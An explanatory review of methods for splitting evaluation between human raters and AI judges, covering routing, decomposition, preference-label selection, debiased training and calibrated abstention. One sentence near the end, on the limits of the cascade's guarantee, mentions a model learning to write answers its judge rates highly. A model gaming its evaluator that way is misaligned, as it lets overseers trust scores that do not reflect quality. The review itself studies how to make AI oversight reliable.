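# Sharing evaluation work between people and AI models: routing, decomposition and assistance

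## How a judgement can be shared between people and models

Evaluating an AI system means judging what it produces. Developers use these judgements to compare models, train new ones, and watch for harmful behaviour in models already in use. The judge may have to decide whether a sentence is factually accurate, which of two answers to a prompt is better, what grade an essay or a proof deserves, or whether the actions of an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks such as handling someone's email) look safe.

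A person who answers such questions is a rater, or an expert rater if they have training in the subject. An AI model that answers them is an AI judge. Papers also call it an "AI rater", "autorater" or "LLM-as-a-judge", where LLM stands for large language model. Either a person or a model can do the whole job alone, but the argument for using both is that each has weaknesses.

### What people and AI judges get wrong

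People are slow at checking what models write. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had 475 paid participants check single sentences written by Gemini, Google's AI model, with access to the web. They checked about 25 sentences an hour. Individual raters were right 75.1% of the time, compared with 87.7% for an AI judge built for the same task. Pooling several raters per sentence raised human accuracy to 80.6% but took several times the labour. The problem probably gets worse as models improve. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) expect supervision to become harder as a system becomes more capable relative to its overseer, so they do not want to rely on human overseers alone.

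AI judges are fast and cheap, but they tend to fail together. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence follows from another, on 1,000 items that 100 people had each labelled. If the models erred independently, fewer than one item in the thousand would defeat all nine. All nine went wrong on 51. Statisticians express such overlap as an effective number of judges,

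n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

where n is the size of the panel and ρ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, the panel carries about 2.2 judges' worth of independent evidence. Its majority vote reached 72.0%, against 71.8% for its best single member, and on a second dataset it trailed the best member by 6.5 points.

"Wrong" here means only that a model disagreed with the majority of 100 people, and a third of the items came from the group where people disagreed most. Some of the overlap may therefore be several models reading an ambiguous sentence in the same defensible way. But Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found the same pattern on pairs of answers where one is known to be better. Three leading models from different companies (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5) each picked the better answer 91–93%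 of the time, yet they made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. By the formula above, the three count as 1.4 judges.

Using judges from several companies reduces shared errors only partly at best. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reported that errors overlapped more among accurate models and among models from the same developer. But among the leading models that Hossain and colleagues studied, errors were about as correlated across companies as within one. Using a different type of automated judge may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models at grading against a rubric. The two kinds erred in many of the same places, so passing items from one kind to the other gained little.

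The votes alone do not reveal any of this. Human labels showed that when Kohli's nine models all agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality would almost always have been right. Hossain and colleagues therefore recommend using a small set of trusted examples to estimate each judge's accuracy and find the mistakes that judges share. Statisticians can also use such a set to correct an AI judge's average score.

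Adding a second source whose errors differ does not guarantee a better result, though. When Hossain and colleagues added five weaker models to six leading ones, the effective number of judges doubled from 1.9 to 3.8, but the enlarged panel's vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three strongest judges alone. People who judge alongside a stronger model are in much the same position as those five weaker models, so the result depends on how their answers are combined with the model's.

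### Routing, decomposition and assistance

A chatbot might write, "Marie Curie won Nobel Prizes in physics and in chemistry and was born in Vienna." The prizes are right, but she was born in Warsaw, so the sentence as a whole is inaccurate.

Routing, which some papers call hybridisation, means choosing for each item whether to use the human or the AI judgement. The person and the AI judge work without seeing each other's answers. For example, an AI judge might mark the Curie sentence "inaccurate" with high confidence, and the evaluator accepts the verdict. The AI judge is unsure about the next sentence, which concerns a village council election, so a person looks it up.

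Decomposition splits one judgement into smaller questions and combines the answers. For the Curie sentence, the questions would be whether she won the physics prize, whether she won the chemistry prize, and whether she was born in Vienna. If any part is false, the sentence is inaccurate. Different judges can answer different parts. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested a version in which a model splits the item and answers each part, people answer the parts where the model's confidence is below 0.8, and the model assembles a final answer. The method depends on the split, since the Curie sentence would be judged accurate if the birthplace question were left out.

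With assistance, a person still makes the judgement but first sees AI-produced material. This could be a web page giving Curie's birthplace, a critique pointing to the word "Vienna", or a suggested verdict. The danger is over-reliance, where the rater accepts AI help that is wrong and does worse than they would have without it. For example, a rater who sees a suggested verdict of "accurate" might skip a check they would otherwise have made.

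The methods can be combined. An evaluator may route uncertain items to people and then have the model assist those people, in which case the model is helping with the items where its confidence is lowest.

### Labels, confidence and thresholds

To score any judge, an evaluator needs a reference label for each item, which is the answer treated as correct. Reference labels may come from an answer key, experts or unusually careful raters. Jain and colleagues call theirs "golden labels". Accuracy is the share of items on which a judge matches the reference label, so if the label is wrong, a correct judgement is counted as an error.

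Several raters often judge the same item, and a majority vote takes the most common answer. With more than two possible answers, the winner may have less than half the votes, so "plurality vote" is more exact. Ties need a separate rule; Jain and colleagues, for example, marked tied sentences as inaccurate.

Confidence is a number, usually between 0 and 1, meant to reflect how likely an answer is to be right. People and models can both give one when asked. The evaluator can also ask a model the same question many times and count how often it gives the same answer. Jain and colleagues sampled their AI judge 50 times per sentence, discarded the badly formatted replies and used the share of the remaining replies that gave the most common verdict as the confidence.

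Confidence scores have two separate qualities, calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches accuracy. If scores are well calibrated, about 80% of the answers given at 0.8 are right. A common measure, expected calibration error, sorts answers into bands of similar confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bands. Discrimination is how well the scores rank right answers above wrong ones. Its usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random scores would give an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

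A judge's confidence scores can have good calibration without good discrimination, or the reverse. Suppose two AI judges are each right on 70 items out of 100. One gives every answer a confidence of 0.70, which is perfectly calibrated but useless for picking out errors, with an AUROC of 0.5. The other gives 0.99 to each right answer and 0.95 to each wrong one. It is badly overconfident, but a threshold of 0.97 separates all 30 wrong answers from the right ones. Routing depends on discrimination. Rescaling the scores can fix calibration, but it doesn't change AUROC as long as it preserves their order. On the deception-detection tasks in their collection, Xu and colleagues found an AUROC of about 0.50 for every confidence measure they tried.

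Threshold routing, the simplest method, uses the AI's answer if its confidence is above some value T and otherwise asks a person, so raising T sends more items to people. To choose T, Xu and colleagues tried values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01 on 40% of their items, kept the one with the highest combined accuracy, and measured the result on the remaining 60%. Using separate items matters because a threshold chosen and scored on the same items is partly fitted to chance patterns in them, so it will look better than it is.

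### The arithmetic of complementarity

Complementarity means that combining human and AI judgements is more accurate than using either alone. The possible gain depends on the items where the two disagree and one is right. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) call the share of items on which only the human is right "opportunity" and the share on which only the AI is right "risk".

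The two sources have in common the items that both get right, so their accuracies can differ only through these two shares:

human accuracy = AI accuracy + opportunity − risk.

Now imagine an oracle router, which picks a correct answer whenever either source has one. It keeps everything the AI got right and adds everything that only the human got right:

oracle accuracy = AI accuracy + opportunity.

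The oracle therefore beats the AI by the opportunity. It beats the human by the risk, as subtracting the first equation from the second shows. Its gain over the better source is whichever of these is smaller:

oracle gain = the smaller of opportunity and risk.

An invented example makes the quantities concrete. A person and an AI judge each assess the same 1,000 items:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
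| Person right | 500 | 100 |
| Person wrong | 200 | 200 |

The AI is right on 700 items (70%) and the person on 600 (60%). Opportunity is 10% and risk is 20%, which matches the person's accuracy, since 70 + 10 − 20 = 60. An oracle would reach 80%, ten points above the AI. Measured figures can be similar. Across eight safety-related datasets, Shi and colleagues found an opportunity of 12.7% and a risk of 15.5% for one of their models.

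The ten-point opportunity cannot be calculated from accuracy alone. If the person's and the AI's errors in the example were independent, the opportunity would be 60% of the AI's 300 errors, or 18% of all items. It is only 10% because the two tend to fail on the same items. Shi and colleagues call this eight-point difference the excess joint error, and it is subtracted from both the opportunity and the risk.

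A real router can only estimate who will be right on each item. Suppose it sends 150 of the 1,000 items to people, and that only the person is right on 60 of those and only the AI is right on 40. On the other 50, both are right or both are wrong, so the choice doesn't affect accuracy. The router corrects 60 errors and introduces 40, which raises accuracy from 70% to 72%, two points out of a possible ten. Sending 150 items at random would lower accuracy, because on average it would correct 15 errors and introduce 30.

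Suppose a human label costs 2 dollars and an AI label costs 2 cents. The AI has to judge every item because routing depends on its confidence.

| | Accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 70% | $20 |
| People alone | 60% | $2,000 |
| Router | 72% | $320 |

Routing costs 300 dollars in human labour and gets 20 more items right, so each extra correct item costs 15 dollars. With three raters per item and the same counts, each would cost 45 dollars. The example also leaves out the cost of the labelled items needed to set the threshold. The price of 2 dollars is invented. For comparison, Shi and colleagues paid raters 15 dollars for a session of about an hour. At the pace of the raters in Jain and colleagues' study, that is roughly 60 cents a label, or a little over 3 dollars for the 5.5 labels each sentence received on average.

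Even a confidence score with perfect discrimination would cost more to use than the oracle. It would send all 300 of the AI's errors to people, who can correct only 100 of them. Accuracy would reach the full 80%, but human labour would cost 600 dollars, compared with 200 for the oracle. A good router therefore needs information about the person as well as the model.

Assistance changes the counts in the table. Suppose that raters see the AI's verdict, and the items that both get right rise from 500 to 600 while those that only the person gets right fall from 100 to 60. Human accuracy rises from 60% to 66%, but opportunity drops to 6% and the oracle's ceiling falls from 80% to 76%. The raters have become more accurate by agreeing with the AI more often, so a router has less to gain from choosing between them. For this reason, Shi and colleagues report human accuracy separately for the items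 that the AI got right and those that it got wrong.

### Why a gain cannot be assumed

Experiments mostly fail to show that people and AI working together do better than the better of the two alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The meta-analysis, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in October 2024 (MIT Sloan, 2024), reports differences as Hedges' g, the gap between two average scores in units of their standard deviation, corrected for small samples.

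Combinations of people and AI performed better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two performed better alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). Comparing assisted people only with unassisted people can therefore make assistance look successful even when the AI alone would have done better.

The average combines gains and losses. People and AI together did better than either alone where people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone where the AI was better (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues discuss one set of experiments in which both outcomes occurred with the same interface and an AI that was 73% accurate on each task. At classifying bird images, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, four points below the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues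 hypothesize that people who are better at a task are also better at telling when to trust the AI.

The kind of task mattered too. Tasks that involve choosing among fixed options showed losses (g = −0.27), while the estimate for tasks that involve creating something was positive but not distinguishable from zero (g = 0.19, 34 effect sizes). Most judging of AI outputs is a choice among fixed options, so it falls in the group that showed losses. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference.

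The meta-analysis is strong evidence against assuming that assistance is worthwhile, but it provides very little evidence about routing or decomposition. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, which is assistance. Only three experiments assigned separate subtasks to people and AI in advance. Their average effect was positive (g = 0.22), but the interval ran from −0.42 to 0.87, which is compatible with a clear loss or a large gain.

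Generative AI has not changed the overall pattern. For *AutoAnalysis* (2026), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone had AI agents search for and screen newer studies and extract their data, which produced a set of 420 papers with almost no overlap with the earlier one. People and AI together again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of the two working alone (g = −0.35), though only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes allowed the second comparison. This time, dividing the work between people and AI was associated with better results. Vaccaro and colleagues treat that link as exploratory because experiments that divide the work may differ in other ways. They also checked their automated pipeline on only 30 papers at each stage.

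Researchers also disagree about how much the older experiments allowed people to learn. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed the studies in the 2024 meta-analysis and found that in the few that gave participants feedback, people and AI together tended to do better than either alone, especially when the AI also gave explanations. With so few studies, this finding is tentative, but it is relevant to raters, who may judge hundreds of items without being told which they got wrong.

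Even when the AI is the better judge overall, Jain and colleagues suggest that confidence-based routing may isolate a subset of items on which people still outperform it. People could judge those items with or without AI assistance, and combinations of people and AI have tended to bring gains where people are the better judges.

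## Choosing which preference comparisons people should label

Confidence-based routing is designed to get each verdict right. But developers also collect judgements to train models, and then the quality of the trained model is what matters. One wrong label in ten thousand may not harm the model, and a few hundred well-chosen human labels may improve it a lot.

A preference label records which of two answers to a prompt a judge prefers. Developers use thousands of these labels to train a reward model, which scores answers so that preferred ones tend to score higher. The reward model can then stand in for the judge, for example by scoring a chatbot's answers during training.

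In *Hybrid Preferences*, Miranda, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked which comparisons people should label if an AI model labels the rest. Their method, HyPER (hybrid preference router), searches for the mix of human and AI labels that will produce the best reward model.

### How HyPER picks a mixture

HyPER starts from a dataset in which every comparison has both human and AI labels. Miranda and colleagues built such a dataset, MultiPref, with 10,461 comparisons. Two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each comparison on a five-point scale (Jha, 2026, *Whose Gold?*).

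If each comparison has both a human label and an AI label, a researcher can build any mixture by choosing which label to use for each comparison. Miranda and colleagues built many mixtures, trained a reward model on each, and scored the models on a benchmark.

They then fitted a predictor to the results. Its inputs describe the comparisons that have human labels in a given mixture, such as their subject, the complexity of the request, the level of safety concern and the similarity of the two answers. Its output is the reward model's expected score. The simplest predictor of this kind is a weighted sum,

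predicted score = a + w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + …,

where c₁ is the number of human-labelled comparisons with some feature, say a moderate safety concern, and w₁ is the estimated gain from adding one more. A predictor with squared terms can also capture diminishing returns, where the first hundred human labels on safety prompts help more than the tenth hundred.

Finally, HyPER searches for the mixture with the highest predicted score within the budget for human labels. The search takes little compute because it uses the predictor instead of training a reward model for every candidate.

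HyPER differs from threshold routing, which uses the AI's confidence on each item. Suppose an AI judge is unsure about 1,000 comparisons between poems and confident about 1,000 comparisons between answers on medication, though it gets some of the medication comparisons wrong. Threshold routing would send people the poems. If human labels on poems barely change the reward model's score, HyPER would send people the medication comparisons instead, without checking whether the AI's label on any particular comparison is correct.

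### What the mixtures gained and what they cost

Miranda and colleagues compared HyPER with all-human labels, all-AI labels and random mixtures. On RewardBench, a benchmark of answer pairs covering chat, safety and reasoning, HyPER's mixtures produced reward models that scored 7–13% better than those trained on either source alone. The gain was 2–3% in best-of-N selection, where a model writes several answers and the reward model picks one. This is complementarity, measured by the quality of the reward model rather than the accuracy of the labels.

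Human labels helped most on prompts with moderate safety concerns or moderate complexity. One plausible reason is that AI judges already handle simple requests and blatantly harmful ones, while both people and AI judges struggle with the most complex requests.

The labelling budget for the final mixture excludes the labels needed to fit the predictor. MultiPref required nearly 42,000 human judgements, four for each comparison. Because people had already labelled all of MultiPref, routing saves human labour only when a developer applies the predictor to new comparisons. Miranda and colleagues found that the gains carried over to other base models and to preference datasets the predictor had not seen, so one double-labelled dataset may serve several projects. Fitting the predictor also requires training a reward model on each mixture. To target a different benchmark, a developer would have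 to score all of those reward models again and refit the predictor.

The value of a human label also depends on how people produce it. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes how people and AI models together curated millions of preference pairs. In a test on one round of this process, a reward model with an average score of 71.0 gained 0.4 points from labels by people who saw only the conversation and the two answers. It gained 3.2 points when people also had written guidelines, search engines and AI assistants. The first gain is too small to tell from noise, since the sets of comparisons behind the two figures could themselves differ by up to 0.6 points. In a related test, filtering by AI models alone added only 0.1 points. How people label comparisons may therefore matter more than which comparisons a router sends them.

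### Whose preferences count as better

HyPER needs a benchmark to define a good reward model, so the quality of its choices depends on that benchmark. Liu and colleagues compared 31 open reward models and found that raising a RewardBench score from about 80 to over 90 did not reliably improve scores on seven newer benchmarks. The best-of-N results are somewhat reassuring because they come from other tests, but the gains are much smaller.

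The human labels raise a similar problem, because a router fitted to expert labels might send different comparisons to people than one fitted to crowd labels. Jha suggests this but did not test it. In the 2,885 MultiPref comparisons where the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers did too, he found that experts and crowdworkers preferred opposite answers 9.2% of the time. Across the whole dataset, the two experts gave different verdicts on half of the comparisons. Jha also found that three AI judges agreed with the crowd more often than with the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points, so a crowd label is more likely than an expert label to repeat what the AI has already provided.

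Much of this disagreement reflects differing tastes or unclear prompts rather than error. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that annotators' preferences diverged on about 39% of MultiPref's comparisons. In a sample they examined by hand, differing tastes in length contributed to 38% of cases, unclear prompts to 20%, and mistakes in the answers to only 14%. Where tastes differ, replacing the AI's label with a person's substitutes one taste for another rather than correcting an error, and a reward model trained on the result will still tend to strongly prefer one answer.

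### Do better labels make a better chatbot?

HyPER's experiments cover only reward models and best-of-N selection. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) points out that these experiments do not show whether the chosen mixtures also help when developers train a language model on them.

*RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) has an AI model label every comparison and trains a reward model on those labels. It then ranks the comparisons by how strongly the reward model agrees with the AI's label. Labels the reward model disagrees with are more likely to be wrong. RLTHF automatically flips the labels with the strongest disagreement and sends people the next comparisons in the ranking. It then trains a new reward model and repeats the process for several rounds.

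This avoids the need for a double-labelled dataset like HyPER's, but it still needs repeated training. With human labels on 6–7% of comparisons, the reward model's accuracy rose from 74.7% to 89.6% on a dialogue dataset and from 78.8% to 88.0% on a summarisation dataset. Xu and colleagues then trained language models with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from preference labels without a separate reward model. The table gives the share of test prompts on which an AI judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, preferred the trained model's answer to the starting model's.

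| Labels used in training | Dialogue | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| All AI | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| AI plus random human labels | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| AI plus targeted human labels | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| All human | 55.7% | 60.2% |

Targeting human labels clearly worked better than assigning the same number at random. It even beat having people label every comparison, which Xu and colleagues attribute to RLTHF leaving out noisy comparisons when it trains the reward model. So the gain does not come from routing alone. When they kept the doubtful AI labels and did not repeat the human ones to give them more weight, five rounds of human labelling raised accuracy on the dialogue data only from 75.0% to 75.8%.

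### Choosing whose preferences to ask about

Ding and colleagues studied a case with no single right label, because users have different preferences. Their data consists of profiles of many users, and an AI model predicts which of two answers each user would prefer. If its predictions are worse for some users than for others, a budget spent to improve predictions on average may leave those users poorly served.

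Their method, welfare-aware preference acquisition (WAPA), first estimates how wrong each AI label is likely to be. Let p be the labelling model's probability that the user prefers the first answer, and m the average probability given by three other models. If m is right, the expected squared error of p is

s = m(1 − p)² + (1 − m)p².

If the labelling model gives a probability of 0.9 and the other models average 0.3, s is 0.57. If the labelling model gives 0.5, s is 0.25 whatever the others give. WAPA would send the first comparison to a person, while a method based on the labelling model's own uncertainty would send the second. WAPA can therefore catch the labelling model's confident mistakes, provided that the other models don't share them.

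WAPA then weights each score by the user it concerns. Users in a group the developer chooses to favour get a higher weight, and the developer can also raise the weight for users whose preferences the current labels represent badly. WAPA picks the comparison with the largest estimated benefit, updates that user's estimated label quality, and repeats until the budget runs out. It does all of this before anyone sees a human label, so it needs no double-labelled data.

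Ding and colleagues trained language models with DPO on four collections of user profiles, using true labels for 20% of the comparisons and AI labels for the rest. They then measured how well each model predicted preferences on new comparisons. WAPA closed 75–86% of the gap between training on AI labels only and training on true labels only. Choosing comparisons by the labelling model's uncertainty closed 40–49%, and BAL-PM, an existing method that selects for disagreement between models and for varied prompts, closed 50–59%. The gap was small, however, so WAPA's lead over BAL-PM was only 0.30–0.52 points on a 100-point scale.

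Favouring particular users had more effect on the labels than on the trained models. When a setting favoured one group of users and also gave weight to badly represented ones, label quality for the favoured group rose by about 4 points and the average fell by at most 0.2. But when Ding and colleagues trained models under four settings on two of the collections, no measure changed by more than 0.13 points. Choosing informative comparisons affected the trained model more than choosing whom to favour.

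These tests used synthetic preferences, and the "human" labels came from the dataset rather than from people. In a small follow-up, 13 people ranked generated answers by how well they suited a given profile. WAPA's average rank was about the same as that of a model trained on all the true labels (2.30 against 2.31, where 1 is best), but the fully labelled model came first more often (38% of the time against 27%).

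### Correcting the AI labels that remain

Even with good routing, most of the labels come from the AI. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia and colleagues, 2026) uses human labels to correct the training process as a whole, much as statisticians correct an AI judge's average score.

Training a model means lowering its loss, a number that measures how badly the model fits the labels. If the AI's labels are biased, so is the loss. On comparisons that have both kinds of label, a developer can compute the loss twice, once with each, and the difference estimates the bias. Xia and colleagues' method, debiased DPO, subtracts it:

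corrected loss = loss on the AI labels − (loss with AI labels − loss with human labels),

where the part in brackets uses only the double-labelled comparisons. The method also reweights those comparisons if their answers came from a different model than the rest.

Simply mixing in the human labels helps much less. In the main experiments, Xia and colleagues flipped 40% of the labels at random to imitate a bad AI judge, then restored the true label on a random 20% of comparisons. After mixing, 32% of the labels were still wrong. The figures below are win rates against reference answers, as judged by another AI model. Both tasks used the lower of two randomness settings.

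| Training method | Summaries | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on mixed labels | 65.0% | 55.3% |
| Debiased DPO | 78.8% | 67.1% |
| DPO on all true labels | 80.4% | 68.0% |

The correction closed about 90% of the gap to training on true labels. But random flips are easier to correct than the errors of real AI judges, which tend to follow patterns, such as preferring longer answers. In a more realistic test on dialogue, a small model provided the AI labels and a larger one stood in for people. The two models agreed on 62% of comparisons. The correction raised the win rate from 72.3% to 79.1%. Training on only the larger model's labels gave 83.7%, so the correction closed about 60% of the gap. Because the test used no human labels, it shows how well the method recovers a stronger model's preferences.

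Correcting an AI judge also takes fewer human labels when the judge agrees with people more often. In Xia and colleagues' error bound, the term for human labels grows with √(ν/n), where ν is the rate at which the AI and people disagree and n is the number of human labels. Halving the disagreement rate therefore reduces that term as much as doubling the number of human labels.

Correction and routing need different samples, though. The correction works if the double-labelled comparisons are representative of the rest, but a router picks unusual ones. If the AI is wrong on 30% of all comparisons but on 60% of those a router sends to people, the estimated bias will be far too large. The reweighting for different answer-writing models doesn't fix this. A developer who wants to do both can reserve part of the human labelling budget for a random sample. Ding and colleagues tried a related correction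 on top of WAPA's choices. It left the average about the same but improved predictions for the users the model served worst.

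## AI judges that pass uncertain items on, with a bound on their errors

A developer who trains a model on AI labels can tolerate some wrong ones, but someone who uses an AI judge's verdicts directly, for example to decide which of two chatbots to release, needs to know how often those verdicts are wrong. Ordinary threshold routing doesn't guarantee an error rate, because a threshold that worked well on past items may have done so partly by luck.

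Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, showed how to choose a confidence threshold that comes with a statistical guarantee. In their approach, called selective evaluation, the AI judge compares two answers and gives a verdict only if its confidence reaches the threshold. Otherwise it abstains. The user sets a target, such as 90% agreement with human preferences, and the method looks for a threshold that meets it while keeping coverage, the share of items that receive a verdict, as high as possible.

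### Simulating a group of annotators

Coverage depends on how well the confidence score separates verdicts that people would share from those they would reject. Jung and colleagues first tried two common scores, the probability a model assigns to its verdict and the confidence it outputs when prompted for one. Both were far too high. For GPT-4-turbo on AlpacaEval, a set of paired chatbot answers, the expected calibration error was about 0.22 with either score.

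Their alternative, Simulated Annotators, copies the practice of asking several people and seeing whether they agree. The prompt gives the model five comparisons with one annotator's choices and asks it to predict that annotator's choice on a new one. The evaluator repeats this with examples from four other annotators and averages the probabilities from the five runs. If the runs give answer A probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.5, the verdict is A with a confidence of 0.70.

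This lowered GPT-4-turbo's calibration error from 0.217 to 0.095 and raised its AUROC from 0.642 to 0.723. The error still fell to 0.113 when Jung and colleagues gave the example comparisons random labels, so most of the improvement in calibration did not come from imitating real people. An AUROC of 0.72 is modest, and a judge with this score will abstain on many items it would have got right.

### Choosing a threshold from calibration data

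To set the threshold, the evaluator needs a calibration set, which is a sample of items that people have labelled. Jung and colleagues used 500 in their main experiments. For each candidate threshold, the evaluator counts the accepted items, n, and the disagreements with people among them, k. The observed rate k/n may be low by chance, so the method uses an upper bound instead:

upper bound = the largest R for which P(Bin(n, R) ≤ k) ≥ δ.

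Here Bin(n, R) is the number of disagreements among n items if each item has probability R of producing a disagreement. The user chooses δ, the acceptable chance that the bound is too low. With δ at 10%, the true disagreement rate is at or below the bound for at least 90% of possible calibration sets.

The invented example below has 500 calibration items, a limit of 10% on disagreement and a δ of 10%.

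| Threshold | Accepted | Disagreements | Observed rate | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 100 | 4 | 4.0% | 7.8% |
| 0.90 | 200 | 12 | 6.0% | 8.8% |
| 0.80 | 300 | 22 | 7.3% | 9.7% |
| 0.70 | 380 | 34 | 8.9% | 11.1% |
| 0.60 | 440 | 48 | 10.9% | 13.1% |

The method starts with the strictest threshold and works down until a bound exceeds 10%. It therefore chooses 0.80, which covers 60% of the items. An evaluator who looked only at the observed rates would choose 0.70 and cover 76%, but the data don't support that choice. When Jung and colleagues chose the threshold this way for GPT-4-turbo on pairs of summaries, the results met a 90% target in only 47.5% of 1,000 random splits of the data.

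Upper bounds are not enough if the evaluator simply picks the best-looking threshold, because each bound has up to a 10% chance of being too low. Suppose an evaluator tests 20 thresholds that are all slightly too lax. If the tests were independent, the chance that at least one would pass could be as high as 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. Real thresholds accept many of the same items, so the chance is lower, but it can still be well above 10%.

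The standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides δ by the number of tests. With five thresholds, each test gets a δ of 2%, and the first three bounds in the table rise to 10.2%, 10.5% and 11.1%. No threshold passes, so the AI judge cannot be used.

Jung and colleagues avoid this loss with fixed-sequence testing, which sets the order of the tests in advance and stops at the first failure. The procedure can select a bad threshold only if the first bad one in the sequence passes its test. The chance of that is at most δ, so δ does not have to be divided among the tests.

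The judge is then guaranteed, with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of calibration set, to agree with people on at least a fraction 1 − α of the items it accepts, where α is the limit on disagreement.

### Trying cheap judges first

When one judge abstains on an item, the item can go to a stronger judge. Jung and colleagues built such a cascade from Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo, in that order. These models are now old, but the guarantee doesn't depend on which models are used.

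Each judge has its own threshold, calibrated on the items that earlier judges passed along. With three judges, each calibration uses δ/3, so the chance that any of the three thresholds is bad is at most δ. The disagreement rate of the whole cascade is a weighted average of the three judges' rates, so it can't exceed the highest of them.

The table shows the results over 1,000 random splits with δ at 10%. ChatArena contains real users' conversations with chatbots, and Auto-J is a benchmark for AI judges that also allows ties.

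| Data | Target agreement | Coverage | Splits that met the target | Verdicts from GPT-4-turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 90% | 55.7% | 90.8% | 43.5% |
| ChatArena | 85% | 63.2% | 91.0% | 17.5% |
| Auto-J | 80% | 42.6% | 90.2% | 28.9% |

When GPT-4-turbo judged every item, it agreed with people only about 78% of the time on ChatArena and 63% on Auto-J.

The cascade's savings depend on what it is compared with. On ChatArena, the cascade with five simulated annotators cost 43% less than GPT-4-turbo with the same five prompts, but 2.8 times as much as asking GPT-4-turbo once. With one simulated annotator, it cost 34% less than a single pass of GPT-4-turbo, and coverage fell only from 63.2% to 60.9%. Lowering the target to 80% cut the cost to about a fifth of a single pass, with 77.6% coverage. A cascade without GPT-4-turbo cost about an eighth as much as a single pass and covered 68.3%.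 These costs include only payments for OpenAI's models, not human labour.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee covers the average over accepted items. If 80% of them are casual questions with 95% agreement and 20% are medical questions with 70% agreement, the average is 90%, which meets a 90% target. An evaluator who needs 90% agreement on the medical questions has to calibrate on those separately, which takes more labels.

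New items must also resemble the calibration items. Jung and colleagues tested one kind of mismatch by calibrating on answers from some chatbots and judging answers from others. The cascade still met its targets in more than 90% of splits, though coverage at the 85% target was 55.4%, compared with 63.2% in the main test. A change of subject or language, or a model that has learned to write answers the judge rates highly, could do more damage.

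People still need to judge the items that no AI judge accepts, which make up 36.8% of comparisons at the 85% target on ChatArena. These items are also harder for people. When Jung and colleagues collected three to five new labels per item, an average of 82% of annotators agreed with the majority on items where the cascade had abstained, compared with 90% on items it had accepted. A single human label on an abstained item is therefore less reliable than usual.

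The guarantee also does not make up for an uninformative confidence score. If confidence ranks answers no better than chance, as on the deception-detection tasks mentioned earlier, raising the threshold does not improve agreement. A judge whose overall agreement is below the target will then also fall short on the items above any threshold, so the method will nearly always reject every threshold.

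Finally, the target is agreement with people, who may be wrong. This matters less for preferences than for facts, where most raters can share a misconception.

### Searching for evidence before abstaining

An AI judge may be unsure about an answer because it doesn't know a fact that a web search might supply. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) had AI judges decide whether answers to factual questions were correct. A judge first relies on its own knowledge. If its confidence is below a threshold, it receives three web search results and judges again. If its confidence is then below a second threshold, it abstains.

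With Qwen3-8B as both the answering model and the judge, and a 20% limit on errors, coverage rose from 7% to 82% on NQ-Open and from 5% to 74% on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. The search results do not explain all of the increase. On HotpotQA, coverage reached 57% when the judge received the second prompt with the space for search results left empty, so the wording of that prompt seems to have made the confidence score more useful. The search results did raise the accuracy of the judge's verdicts on HotpotQA, from 58% to 76%.

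This study also shows that correcting for multiple tests can greatly reduce coverage. The method searches for the pair of thresholds with the highest coverage, and 1,000 calibration items can produce up to a million pairs. The main results do not correct for this search. With a Bonferroni correction, coverage fell from 82% to 5% on NQ-Open and from 74% to 30% on HotpotQA, though it stayed above 90% on two easier datasets. Badshah and colleagues point out that this correction is much stricter than necessary, since neighbouring pairs accept almost the same items. Without the correction, average error rates stayed within the limit in every test, but the formal guarantee does not cover the pair that the search selects.

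No people took part in these experiments. Another AI model produced the reference labels by comparing each answer with a known correct one. The results exclude items on which the judge abstained.

### Choosing among more than two answers

Developers often want a judge to pick the best of many answers, but its confidence is harder to interpret when there are more than two. With two candidates, the preferred one has a probability of at least 0.5. With twenty, the probability is divided among so many answers that a higher top probability may no longer mean a more reliable choice.

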